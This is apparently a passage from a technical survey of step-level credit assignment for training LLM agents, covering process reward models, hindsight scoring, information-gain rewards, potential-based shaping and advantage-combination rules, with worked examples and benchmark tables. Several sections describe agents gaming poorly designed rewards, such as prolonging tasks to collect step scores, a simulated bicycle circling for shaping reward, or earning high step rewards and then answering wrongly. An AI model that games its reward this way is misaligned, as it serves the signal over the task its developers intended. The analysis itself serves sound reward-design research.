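A *process reward model* learns to score intermediate steps, so once trained it needs neither a judge nor the correct actions. In maths, such models usually predict whether a step is correct. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that this doesn't suit agents, whose actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back.

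AgentPRM estimates *promise*, the chance that the run will succeed after an action, and *progress*, the change in promise since the previous step. Its training loss is

$$L = L_Q + \beta L_A$$

where $L_Q$ is the squared error in promise, $L_A$ is the squared error in progress, and $\beta$ is 1 in the experiments. If the estimates matched the chances in the six-step example, the wrong edit would have a promise of 0.80 and progress of +0.10. Submitting would have a promise of 1.00 but progress of only +0.05. Promise alone therefore favors the late steps of successful runs, whatever those steps contributed.

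Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it needs, so a model that predicts only promise may score this step too low. A perfect estimate of promise would reflect the need to log in, but real estimates are imperfect, which is why the progress term is useful.

Training labels can come from replay, where the model continues several times from each step. In one version, it continues 16 times, and the step is labeled 1 if any continuation succeeds. AgentPRM instead collects 16 ordinary runs per task and calculates labels with generalized advantage estimation, using its own predictions and the final results. On WebShop, this version of replay used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's method and led to a lower success rate (70.5% against 76.0%).

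This comparison is somewhat unfair to replay because the label is so crude. The wrong edit has an 80% chance of leading to success and the correct edit 95%, so both would almost certainly get a label of 1. A label equal to the share of successful continuations would have kept the difference.

The main tests of AgentPRM used it to guide search. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and the search keeps those with the highest scores. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B with the widest search, on at most about 100 tasks per environment. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and TextCraft involves crafting items from Minecraft recipes.

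| Scoring model | WebShop, success | BabyAI, reward | TextCraft, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome of the run | 57.0% | 83.7 | 43.3% |
| Predicts promise only | 54.5% | 89.1 | 44.3% |
| AgentPRM | 76.0% | 89.8 | 56.7% |

AgentPRM also made PPO training more stable on BabyAI and TextCraft than the other scoring models did. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a simpler label, the average discounted return of all recorded steps that took the same action in the same state. When a state occurs only once, the label is the return from a single run.

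### Scoring with knowledge of the answer or the outcome

A critic can score steps more easily if it is given information that the agent lacks. SWEET-RL, a method for training agents that collaborate with a simulated person on programming and web design, gives its critic the reference solution during training but never shows it to the agent. The critic learns from pairs of runs to score steps so that the better run has the higher total.

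In the bug example, a critic given the correct patch would be able to confirm that step 3 opened the right file. But it might also mark opening the wrong file at step 1 as an error, even if nothing in the bug report ruled that file out. A reference solution makes progress easier to identify, but it doesn't show which choices were reasonable at the time.

Hindsight credit assignment uses the outcome instead. Suppose an agent runs the tests with probability 0.30, but with probability 0.60 among runs known to have succeeded. The ratio of 2 suggests that running them helped. If the probabilities for submitting are 0.95 and 0.96, the ratio is about 1, so submitting gets almost no extra credit.

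Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt this idea in a method called HCAPO. They put the successful final state in the model's prompt and measure how likely the model now finds each action in the run. The hindsight score $h_t$ is based on the average log-probability of the action's tokens:

$$h_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{temp}}\,|a_t|}\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, s_{\text{final}})\right)$$

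$y_j$ are the tokens of action $a_t$, $|a_t|$ is their number, and the temperature $T_{\text{temp}}$ controls how sharply the scores differ. HCAPO then divides $h_t$ by its average over the run and limits the result to a fixed range:

$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar{h}},\, C_{\min},\, C_{\max}\right)$$

HCAPO calculates a step's value as $\rho_t$ times the discounted outcome reward. It normalizes this value and adds it to the run's GRPO score, but ignores negative hindsight scores in successful runs.

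This shortcut changes what the ratio measures. If the average hindsight score in the run is 0.60, running the tests gets a ratio of 1.0, while submitting gets 1.6 before clipping. Dividing by each action's ordinary probability would have ranked running the tests higher. HCAPO therefore tends to favor predictable actions, including routine ones. It also can't separate good steps from bad ones in a failed run, because every value is multiplied by a reward of 0.

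Even so, HCAPO raised a 7B model's success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Sharing credit between neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld rate further, to 96.9%. Without this sharing, HCAPO did about as well as GiGPO did in experiments by Feng and colleagues, where GRPO's results were the same.

### Measuring whether the answer has become more likely

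In a search task, a useful document should make the correct answer easier to predict. Information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO) rewards each step for how much it raises the model's probability of giving that answer. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar score using a frozen copy of the model from before training, which keeps the measure stable while the agent changes.

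TRACE first measures how far the frozen model is from predicting the known answer $y^*$. After $k$ steps, with the history of the run written as $S_k$, this gap is

$$d_k = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_j \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_j \mid S_k, y^*_{<j}) + \epsilon$$

The first term is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.1 in training. The next step's immediate credit is

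$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A step that halves the gap scores log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. The score is 0 if the gap doesn't change and negative if it widens. The scores in a run add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of tool-using steps, so extra steps that find nothing cannot increase the total.

The logarithm is there because equal reductions in the gap do not always represent equal progress. Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half of the remaining uncertainty, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 removes only about 2%.

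A search may return only a list of links, with the useful information appearing once the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages the credit over the current step and the next few:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_{u=k}^{e}\gamma^{u-k}\delta_u}{\sum_{u=k}^{e}\gamma^{u-k}}, \qquad e = \min(k+K-1,\; T-1)$$

The main experiments use $K = 3$ steps and γ = 0.8. The table applies these settings to an invented run of four steps.

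| Step | Gap before | Gap after | Immediate credit | Averaged credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and get a list of links | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Open a useful page | 4.0 | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.63 |
| Open an irrelevant page | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.22 | +0.59 |
| Find the key passage | 2.5 | 0.5 | +1.61 | +1.61 |

Averaging gives the first search some credit for the page it led to. But it also gives the irrelevant page nearly as much credit as the useful one, because the irrelevant page comes just before the key passage. TRACE can't distinguish an earlier step that made a later discovery possible from one that merely came before it.

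If the averaging window reaches the end of the run, TRACE adds a share of the run's GRPO advantage $A_{\text{run}}$:

$$r_k = c_k + \mathbf{1}[e = T-1]\;\lambda_{\text{term}}\,\gamma^{T-k}A_{\text{run}}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{\text{term}}$ is 2. Every token of the step then gets the advantage

$$A = A_{\text{run}} + 0.2\,r_k$$

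Even if every run in the group fails, so that $A_{\text{run}}$ is 0, opening the useful page still gets an advantage of about +0.13.

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on artificial search questions that required several documents. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the live web. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates per response instead of per token. The table shows percentage scores.

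| Model and training | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 7.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 30.0 | 5.1 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 29.7 | 5.4 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| 4B, GiGPO | 27.7 | 4.4 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| 4B, TRACE | 35.6 | 6.7 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 |
| 30B, none | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
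| 30B, GRPO | 36.4 | 10.8 | 45.6 | 37.0 | 32.5 |
| 30B, GSPO | 39.7 | 11.8 | 46.6 | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| 30B, GiGPO | 33.0 | 10.1 | 44.7 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| 30B, TRACE | 42.6 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 38.1 |

TRACE scored highest on every benchmark at both model sizes. It also learned faster: on BrowseComp-Plus, the 30B model did better after 160 rounds of TRACE than after 200 rounds with only outcome rewards. But credit assignment is only one factor in a search agent's performance. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size with different training, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, over three times TRACE's result.

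Further tests on BrowseComp-Plus with the 4B model support the design. Accuracy was 32.4% when the reward was the raw change in log-probability, 34.6% when that change was divided by the remaining gap, and 35.5% with the log-ratio. Giving step credit too much weight lowered accuracy to 31.1%, and averaging over too many steps lowered it to 28.9%, below GRPO. Replacing the original frozen model with a copy from step 200 made little difference (36.1% against 35.6%). Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

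TRACE measures progress toward one known, short answer. A bug can have many correct patches, and a useful test result may not make the exact wording of one patch much easier to predict. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that code and open-ended tasks may need a different measure.

### Do step scores agree with replay?

Better training results do not show that a score has identified the right steps. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) tested more directly whether scores do this, using a fixed 7B model in ALFWorld and 172 steps from earlier runs. At each step, Zhang restored the game, tried several actions and ran 16 continuations from each, then repeated the process with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations, or 160 per step.

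The two sets of replays largely agreed on the size of the effects (correlation 0.736) but agreed much less on how to rank the steps (rank correlation 0.330). A few large effects can produce a high correlation in size even when noise changes the order of the many small ones. Even extensive replay therefore does not reliably show which of two ordinary steps mattered more. The two sets agreed better on the order of steps within a single run, but Zhang could calculate this for only some runs.

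Zhang compared step scores with an older replay that had three repeats. The median correlation was 0.114 for a judge's scores and 0.019 for hindsight scores, so neither showed detectable agreement with the replay. The correlations may be low partly because three repeats allow only four possible success rates. The scoring methods were adaptations of TARL and HCAPO, so the results do not directly test the originals.

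Zhang's audit then tested whether scores help to choose where to intervene in a failed run. For each of 30 failures, Zhang picked a step using scores derived from the model itself, such as its confidence. Zhang used the first set of replays to choose an alternative action at that step and the second to measure how well it worked. The success rate was 8.54 percentage points higher with the alternative than with the original action repeated at the same step.

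Much of this gain may come from trying a better action, regardless of which step the score picks. When Zhang chose steps at random and selected actions by the same rule, the scored steps did better by only 3.3 to 3.5 points, too little to rule out chance. Zhang claimed in the paper's first abstract that no signal beat chance, but in the October 2026 version claims only that the scores' advantage is unresolved. The results also cover only one model in one environment.

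### Can a judge find the important step or the first mistake?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the text of a reasoning step reveals its importance. They sampled 50 continuations at each step of maths solutions by Qwen3 models. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 0.1.

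In one geometry solution, the model begins two steps by writing, in almost the same words, that it may have made a mistake. In the first, it rechecks the problem setup, which has no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, it checks the coordinates of one point and finds a sign error, which raises the chance from about 52% to 94%.

More capable judges beat a baseline that used only the frequency of consequential steps, but they fell far short of the limit set by measurement noise. Du and colleagues also trained critics, which came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers but recovered only a small part of the available signal on correct ones. This is a problem for training, which depends on identifying which steps of a successful run to reinforce. An agent's judge may do better because it also has access to the environment's responses.

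Finding errors is a test of correctness instead of contribution. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs with human labels for the first mistake. They count a step as a mistake only if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something, so merely reading the wrong file does not count.
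- It was wrong on the evidence that the agent had at the time.
- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

The best of six frontier judges found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A judge like TARL's may do better than these figures suggest, because it is given the correct tool calls to compare against.

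Training helped more than model size in locating mistakes. Scout, a 4B model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labeled steps, located them better than all six judges. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. These gains show that Scout's scores help to compare whole runs, but not that they measure each step's contribution. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so even a correctly identified mistake does not always cause the run to fail.

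### Asking for a written rationale can reverse a score

A step score can also depend on how the evaluator produces it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, scored each search for answers to medical questions by how much it increased an evaluator's preference for the target answer. They compared scoring the evidence directly with scoring after the evaluator had written its own supporting text. The two methods disagreed on whether a step helped or hurt in 48.3% of comparisons, compared with only 0.3% when the same method was repeated.

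The likely cause is that the evaluator writes claims of support before the search has found any evidence. Suppose its preference for the target answer rises from 0.40 before a search to 0.70 after it, for a score of +0.30. If writing a confident rationale raises the preference before the search to 0.75, the same search scores −0.05. When Zhang and Li restricted the evaluator's text to what the sources contained, the average score for searches that found evidence became positive again.

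A score can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. TRACE scores answers directly, but it could have a related problem if the history it evaluates includes the agent's own guesses.

### How can a poor ranking still improve training?

Training can work even when step scores rank many pairs of steps wrongly. Suppose a score equals one tenth of the true advantage plus random noise that averages to zero. Over enough runs, the noise cancels out and the updates still point in the right direction. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a score consistently favors predictable commands or confident text, training will encourage them.

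Step scores can also help by ranking runs instead of steps. TARL adds its step scores to the outcome reward, which separates a success without mistakes from one with several. For GRPO, TARL assigned this total to the entire run, so the individual step scores did not affect how credit was divided within it.

Tan and colleagues used PPO to compare this approach with giving each step its own score. Separate scores made training unstable, and rewards fell below those of ordinary PPO. Using one total for the whole run, together with maths problems, raised success from 48.7% to 53.0%. They suggest that separate scores depend too heavily on the judge being right about each step.

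Haiyue Zhang ran a small training experiment to see whether hindsight itself helps. Zhang trained one 1.5B model with scores from a scorer that knew the outcome, and another with scores from a scorer that didn't. The first model was ahead by 1.56 points after three updates and behind by the same amount after six, a difference of two tasks out of 128. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight arm had any variation in outcome rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence about longer training.

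Sensible step scores can fail if the outcome reward outweighs them. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes customer service agents that earned 0.3 for read-only lookups. In failed runs, these lookups had a step advantage of only about +0.05 and an outcome advantage of about −0.87, so training discouraged lookups that the agents needed.

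## How are step scores and later outcomes combined?

A trainer with both step scores and an outcome reward still has to turn them into one advantage for each step. The same scores can rank the same actions differently depending on the rule. Suppose a judge gives these invented scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the actions in the four attempts at the bug:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the wrong file | −0.2 |
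| Run the tests | +0.4 |
| Read the right file | +0.4 |
| Make a wrong edit | −0.6 |
| Make a correct edit | +0.6 |
| Submit working code | 0 |
| Submit broken code | −0.4 |

### Adding the scores to the reward

The simplest rule treats the step score as one more reward:

$$r_t = \beta s_t + \mathbf{1}[t = T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the step's score, $\beta$ its weight, $R$ the outcome reward and $T$ the last step. Training then uses the discounted return, as it would for any other reward. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the six steps of run A have these returns:

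| Step | Score | Return, outcome only | Return, outcome and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the wrong file | −0.2 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Run the tests | +0.4 | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| Read the right file | +0.4 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Make a wrong edit | −0.6 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Make a correct edit | +0.6 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Submit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the outcome alone, a step's return depends only on how close it is to the end. Adding the step scores gives the correct edit the highest return, running the tests the second highest, and the wrong edit the lowest.

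The rule works less well with a judge that gives most steps a positive score. If every step scores 0.5, ten steps earn

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} = 3.26$$

That is more than three times the reward for success. Fixing the bug in six steps earns 2.34 in step scores and 0.59 from the discounted outcome, or 2.93 in total. An agent that works plausibly for ten steps and then fails earns more, so it learns to prolong the task. With β = 0.1, the ten-step failure earns 0.33 and the six-step success earns 0.82, so success is rewarded more than failure. Mostly negative step scores give the agent an incentive to end the run early.

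*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) limits the bonus in another way. It trains computer-use agents that can either operate the screen or call a tool, and it gives a bonus for tool calls that succeed and do more than read information. Calling the same tool with the same arguments gets the bonus only once per run.

An average also stops the total from growing with the number of steps. *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains a model to use visual tools, gives each run the reward

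$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{format}}\,(\lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} + \lambda_{\text{acc}} R_{\text{acc}})$$

$R_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the run's tool calls, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct final answer, and the λs are weights. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if any step has a format error, so one misplaced tag cancels the reward for everything else the agent did. An agent can still raise its average tool score by adding easy calls. The run also gets a single reward, which does not separate good steps from bad ones.

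### Counting the same success more than once

Some step scores already estimate how the run will end. Adding them up then counts the same expected success again at every later step.

Suppose the judge scores each step of run A by the chance of success after it, giving 0.45, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. Without discounting, the return from the first step, reading the wrong file, is 4.55 in scores plus 1 for the outcome, or 5.55, although the agent fixed only one bug. This is almost twice the return from the correct edit in the fifth step, 2.95, because more scores come after the first step.

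Summing step scores can count the same information more than once, depending on what the scores measure. A score for whether a tool call was valid covers only that call, so each later score adds new information. AgentPRM's estimate of promise and a judge's answer to whether the agent is "on track" both predict how the run will end, so summing either one across steps counts the same predicted outcome repeatedly. A trainer can use such a score without summing it, or reward only the change in it from one step to the next.

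### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes also solves an older problem. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a cyclist who gets −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. Going forward and then back now earns +2 and −1, a net gain of 1, so the cyclist can keep gaining reward forever without reaching the goal. Klassen quotes researchers who had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

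The repair is to charge 3 for each move away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ, the *potential*, to every situation, and adds to each step's reward

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over the rest of a run, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_{t+2}) - \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})] + \dots + [\gamma^{T-t+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T)]$$

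Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves only the end and the start. If Φ is 0 once the run is over, the end disappears too, and the new return is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The subtracted amount depends only on the situation, so every action available at that point loses the same amount and the best action stays the same. The value $Q$ of an action and the average value $V$ both fall by $\Phi(s_t)$, so the true advantage does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

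If the true advantages stay the same, the benefit must come from estimating them faster. If γ = 1 and Φ is the chance of success in run A, which starts at 0.50, the shaped rewards are exactly the changes in the chance of success from the original six-step table. The last one also matches, because submitting earns 1 for the outcome and loses the remaining potential of 0.95. Each reward is available as soon as its step ends. As Klassen notes, a good potential is therefore an estimate of the value $V$.

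This helps only if training credits each step mainly with the rewards that soon follow it. The full return from the first step is still 1 − 0.50 = +0.50, compared with +0.20 for the correct edit. When a method adds up all the later rewards, Φ is just another baseline, which can reduce noise but does not separate the steps any further. Generalized advantage estimation with a low λ makes more use of the shaped rewards because it gives less weight to later ones.

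#### Why the potential must end at zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how shaping can fail if the final state's potential isn't set to zero. In his example, one action leads to a goal worth 100 and the other to a goal worth nothing. If the valuable goal has a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, the shaped totals without discounting are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the worthless goal.

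If an LLM agent's run reaches a potential of 0.9 and then hits the step limit, that 0.9 must be subtracted from the last reward. Otherwise, the agent would receive almost as much reward for nearly finishing as for finishing.

Designers sometimes want partial credit, and then they leave the final potential in place. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, trained a model to handle emotional conversations with a simulated user. The simulator tracks how upset the user is, $a$, and how willing to engage, $t$, both from 0 to 100. Each reply earns

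$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

These rewards add up to the user's final state minus the starting state. The final state also determines the outcome reward, so adding the two would count the final state twice. Zhu and colleagues center the step credit so that it moves credit between replies without altering the outcome signal. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the benchmark from −22.4 to +22.4, but that gain includes any improvement the outcome reward would have produced alone.

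#### Why shaping cancels in GRPO

GRPO normally compares only the totals of whole runs. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping changes the total of run $i$ from $R_i$ to $R_i - \Phi(s_1)$. All runs in a group start from the same situation, so they all lose the same amount, and so does their mean:

$$(R_i - \Phi(s_1)) - (\text{mean}(R) - \Phi(s_1)) = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

The standard deviation does not change either, so every advantage is the same as before. A group of four failures still provides no signal, no matter how much progress some of them made. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only methods that assign credit to individual steps.

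If $F_t$ uses γ = 0.95 but the program adds up rewards without discounting, the potentials don't fully cancel. Each run also loses 5% of the potential of every situation it passes through after the start. If the potentials are positive, this penalizes long runs, which the designer probably did not intend.

### Progress under another model

The potential can be a different model's chance of success. If the model in training always fails at a task, its own chance is 0 before and after every step, so the changes don't show which steps helped. A more capable model might finish the task 20% of the time if it takes over before the agent runs the tests, and 50% of the time if it takes over afterward. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding progress measured under another policy like this. The second model must not be too capable, though, because if it can finish the task from any starting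 point, its chance stays close to 1 throughout.

Dense rewards can teach a model something it almost never does by itself, if they are accurate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the exact quotation earned a reward, a 7B model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned it. A 1.7B model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. When models were rewarded for getting closer to the wording, they could learn a quotation they initially had almost no chance of producing.

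That reward scored the finished text, so unlike potential-based shaping, it changed the total rewards and could distinguish between failed attempts. There was also little room for error in the scoring, because the designers knew the exact target text. For a maths problem, Clay and colleagues had a judge look for five components of the known solution. Few real agent tasks have such a precise measure of partial success.

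### Separate advantages for steps and outcomes

Instead of adding rewards first, a trainer can calculate one advantage from the step scores and another from the outcomes, and then add the advantages. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, give step $k$ of a run with $K$ steps

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{l-k}A^{\text{step}}_l + \alpha^{K-k}A^{\text{outcome}}$$

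The method compares each step score with the scores of other attempts at the same step, and each outcome with the other outcomes in the group. The coefficient α, from 0 to 1, discounts later advantages. The table applies a simplified version to the first steps of the four bug-fixing runs, without later step scores, discounting or division by the standard deviation.

| Run | First action | Step score minus average | Outcome minus average | Sum |
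|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the wrong file | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| B | Run the tests | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| C | Run the tests | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | Read the wrong file | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Running the tests averages +0.3, and reading the wrong file averages −0.3. With outcome rewards alone, both would average 0. If GRPO instead combined each run's rewards into one total, the four runs would get +0.95, +1.75, −0.85 and −1.85. That ranks the runs sensibly, but every step in run A, including the wrong edit, would get +0.95.

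Dividing by the standard deviation turns both columns here into +1 and −1, which gives them equal weight, so the wrong file in run A and the tests in run C each end up with 0. The step scores would carry the same weight even if they differed by only 0.01. Small, meaningless differences between a judge's scores can therefore have as much influence as the difference between success and failure.

Wei and colleagues compared the three approaches on a two-step agent that searches Wikipedia and then answers a trivia question. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the step rewards came from the results of the search call.

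| Training | Exact answers | Search results score (maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.09 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 0% | 0 |
| GRPO, rewards merged into one total | 33.5% | 0.37 |
| Separate advantages | 50.1% | 0.39 |

The agents trained on merged and separate rewards searched about equally well and differed mostly in their answers. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that separate advantages give the answer step credit only for the outcome, while the merged total also rewards a wrong answer that follows a good search. Training broke down completely for the outcome-only agent, which did worse than the untrained model and earned nothing for using the search tool. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what outcome rewards can do when training is stable.

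The method doesn't extend easily to long tasks. It compares actions taken from the same situation, so it needs several samples at every step before the last. With eight samples per step, a six-step task needs $8^5$, or 32,768, runs.

PPO needs no such branching, because its critic provides the comparison. In a second experiment, a search agent could take up to four steps, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged each one. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of exact answers rose from 43.2% with only the outcome reward to 44.7% with step rewards added. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from about 90% to almost 100%. Since a formatting mistake can prevent the program from checking the answer, some of the 1.5-point gain may come from better formatting.

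Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each run into single steps and training on each step as a separate example with its own reward. Accuracy fell to 29.3%, below the 33.5% they got with the same split when they trained only on outcomes. The agents trained with step rewards often earned high step rewards and then gave wrong answers.

### When step rewards make an agent worse

Step rewards that seem reasonable can cause problems, as one study of customer service agents shows. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues first gave a step 1.0 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.5–0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a read-only lookup, 0.1 for any other change to the database, −0.1 for an error and −0.2 for a duplicate. The table shows success rates for a 30B model on 50 airline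 tasks, each attempted four times.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO, outcome reward | 54.0% |
| Per-step method, sparse reward | 68.0% |
| Per-step method, first set of step rewards | 54.0% |
| Same step rewards, different combination formula | 56.5% |
| Per-step method, recalibrated step rewards | 69.5% |

With the first set of step rewards, the result was 14 points lower than with the sparse reward. The team attributes about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, 25% to training effort spent on uninformative steps, and only 5% to step and outcome advantages that pointed in opposite directions. By that estimate, the step rewards account for about four points. Ordinary GRPO also ended at 54% without any step rewards, so other settings can lower the result just as much.

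To recalibrate the rewards, the team counted how often each type of step appeared in successful and failed runs. Calls that exactly matched the reference solution appeared in 68.4% of successes and 1.3% of failures, so their reward stayed at 1.0. Lookups appeared in 50.1% of successes and 50.0% of failures, so their reward fell to 0. Other database changes were slightly more common in failures, so they were given a penalty of 0.1. The procedure then checks whether the average advantage for each type of step has the intended sign, and repeats if any does not.

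Recalibration beat the sparse reward by 1.5 points, or three of the 200 attempts. With a 4B model, the gain was 2.1 points. The evidence here that bad step rewards hurt is therefore stronger than the evidence that good ones help. Counting also misses necessary steps that are equally common in successes and failures. Every attempt at the bug ends with a submission, for example, but an agent that stops submitting will never succeed. Giving such steps a reward of 0 is safe only while the outcome reward keeps the agent taking them.

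The other combination formula in the table is

$$A_k = \text{norm}\left(\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\gamma^{l-k}r_l + \gamma^{K-k}R\right) + \lambda A^{\text{outcome}}$$

with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, where "norm" means comparison with the other runs in the group. The outcome enters both terms. This is less harmful than adding up a judge's forecasts, because it only gives the outcome more weight and the extra amount does not grow with the length of the run. In a simulation on 5,952 recorded runs, the formula removed the conflicts between step and outcome advantages. In actual training it recovered only 2.5 of the 14 lost points.

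### Using step scores only when every run fails

Step scores are most useful when outcomes provide no signal. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use them only then. If a group contains both successes and failures, their method is ordinary GRPO. If every run succeeds, it leaves the step scores out, because the model has already solved the task. If every run fails, step $j$ of run $i$ gets the sum of its own and all later step scores, compared with the average of these sums over all steps in the group:

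$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

$S_i$ is the number of steps in run $i$, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the sums. Suppose the model attempts the bug twice and produces only the failed runs C and D. GRPO would give every step 0. VeriGate gives:

| Run | Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
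| C | Run the tests | +0.4 | −0.2 | +1.38 |
| C | Read the right file | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.24 |
| C | Make a wrong edit | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.89 |
| C | Submit broken code | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.81 |
| D | Read the wrong file | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.46 |
| D | Make a wrong edit | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.89 |
| D | Submit broken code | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.81 |

Running the tests and reading the right file now get credit despite the failure. But submitting broken code also gets credit, because no penalties come after it. The method compares sums that start at different points in a run with a single average, and this favors late steps when most scores are negative and early steps when most are positive. If the scorer predicts the final result, the sums also count that prediction repeatedly.

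Agrawal and colleagues tested VeriGate on maths problems, where step scores came from a process reward model. With a 1.5B model, every sampled attempt failed on 46% of the problems in MATH and 83% of those in a harder set, and one pass of GRPO training reduced these shares by only about five points. Averaging the reported accuracies over six benchmarks gives:

| Training of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
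|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without step scores | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every run fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups mattered most. VeriGate did worse than GRPO without this restriction, while even the crude product of scores came close to the full method when the restriction was kept. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the 1.5B model and 1.6 points with a 7B model. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark of competition problems, and its average gain on the other five was about one point.

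The process reward model agreed well with correctness on MATH but much less on harder problems, where every run is likely to fail. VeriGate's gate therefore relies on step scores where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a model finds a style that adds the same amount to every sum $c$ in a group or multiplies them all by the same factor. The proof does not cover adding 0.1 to every step's score, because that raises the sum by 0.1 for each remaining step.

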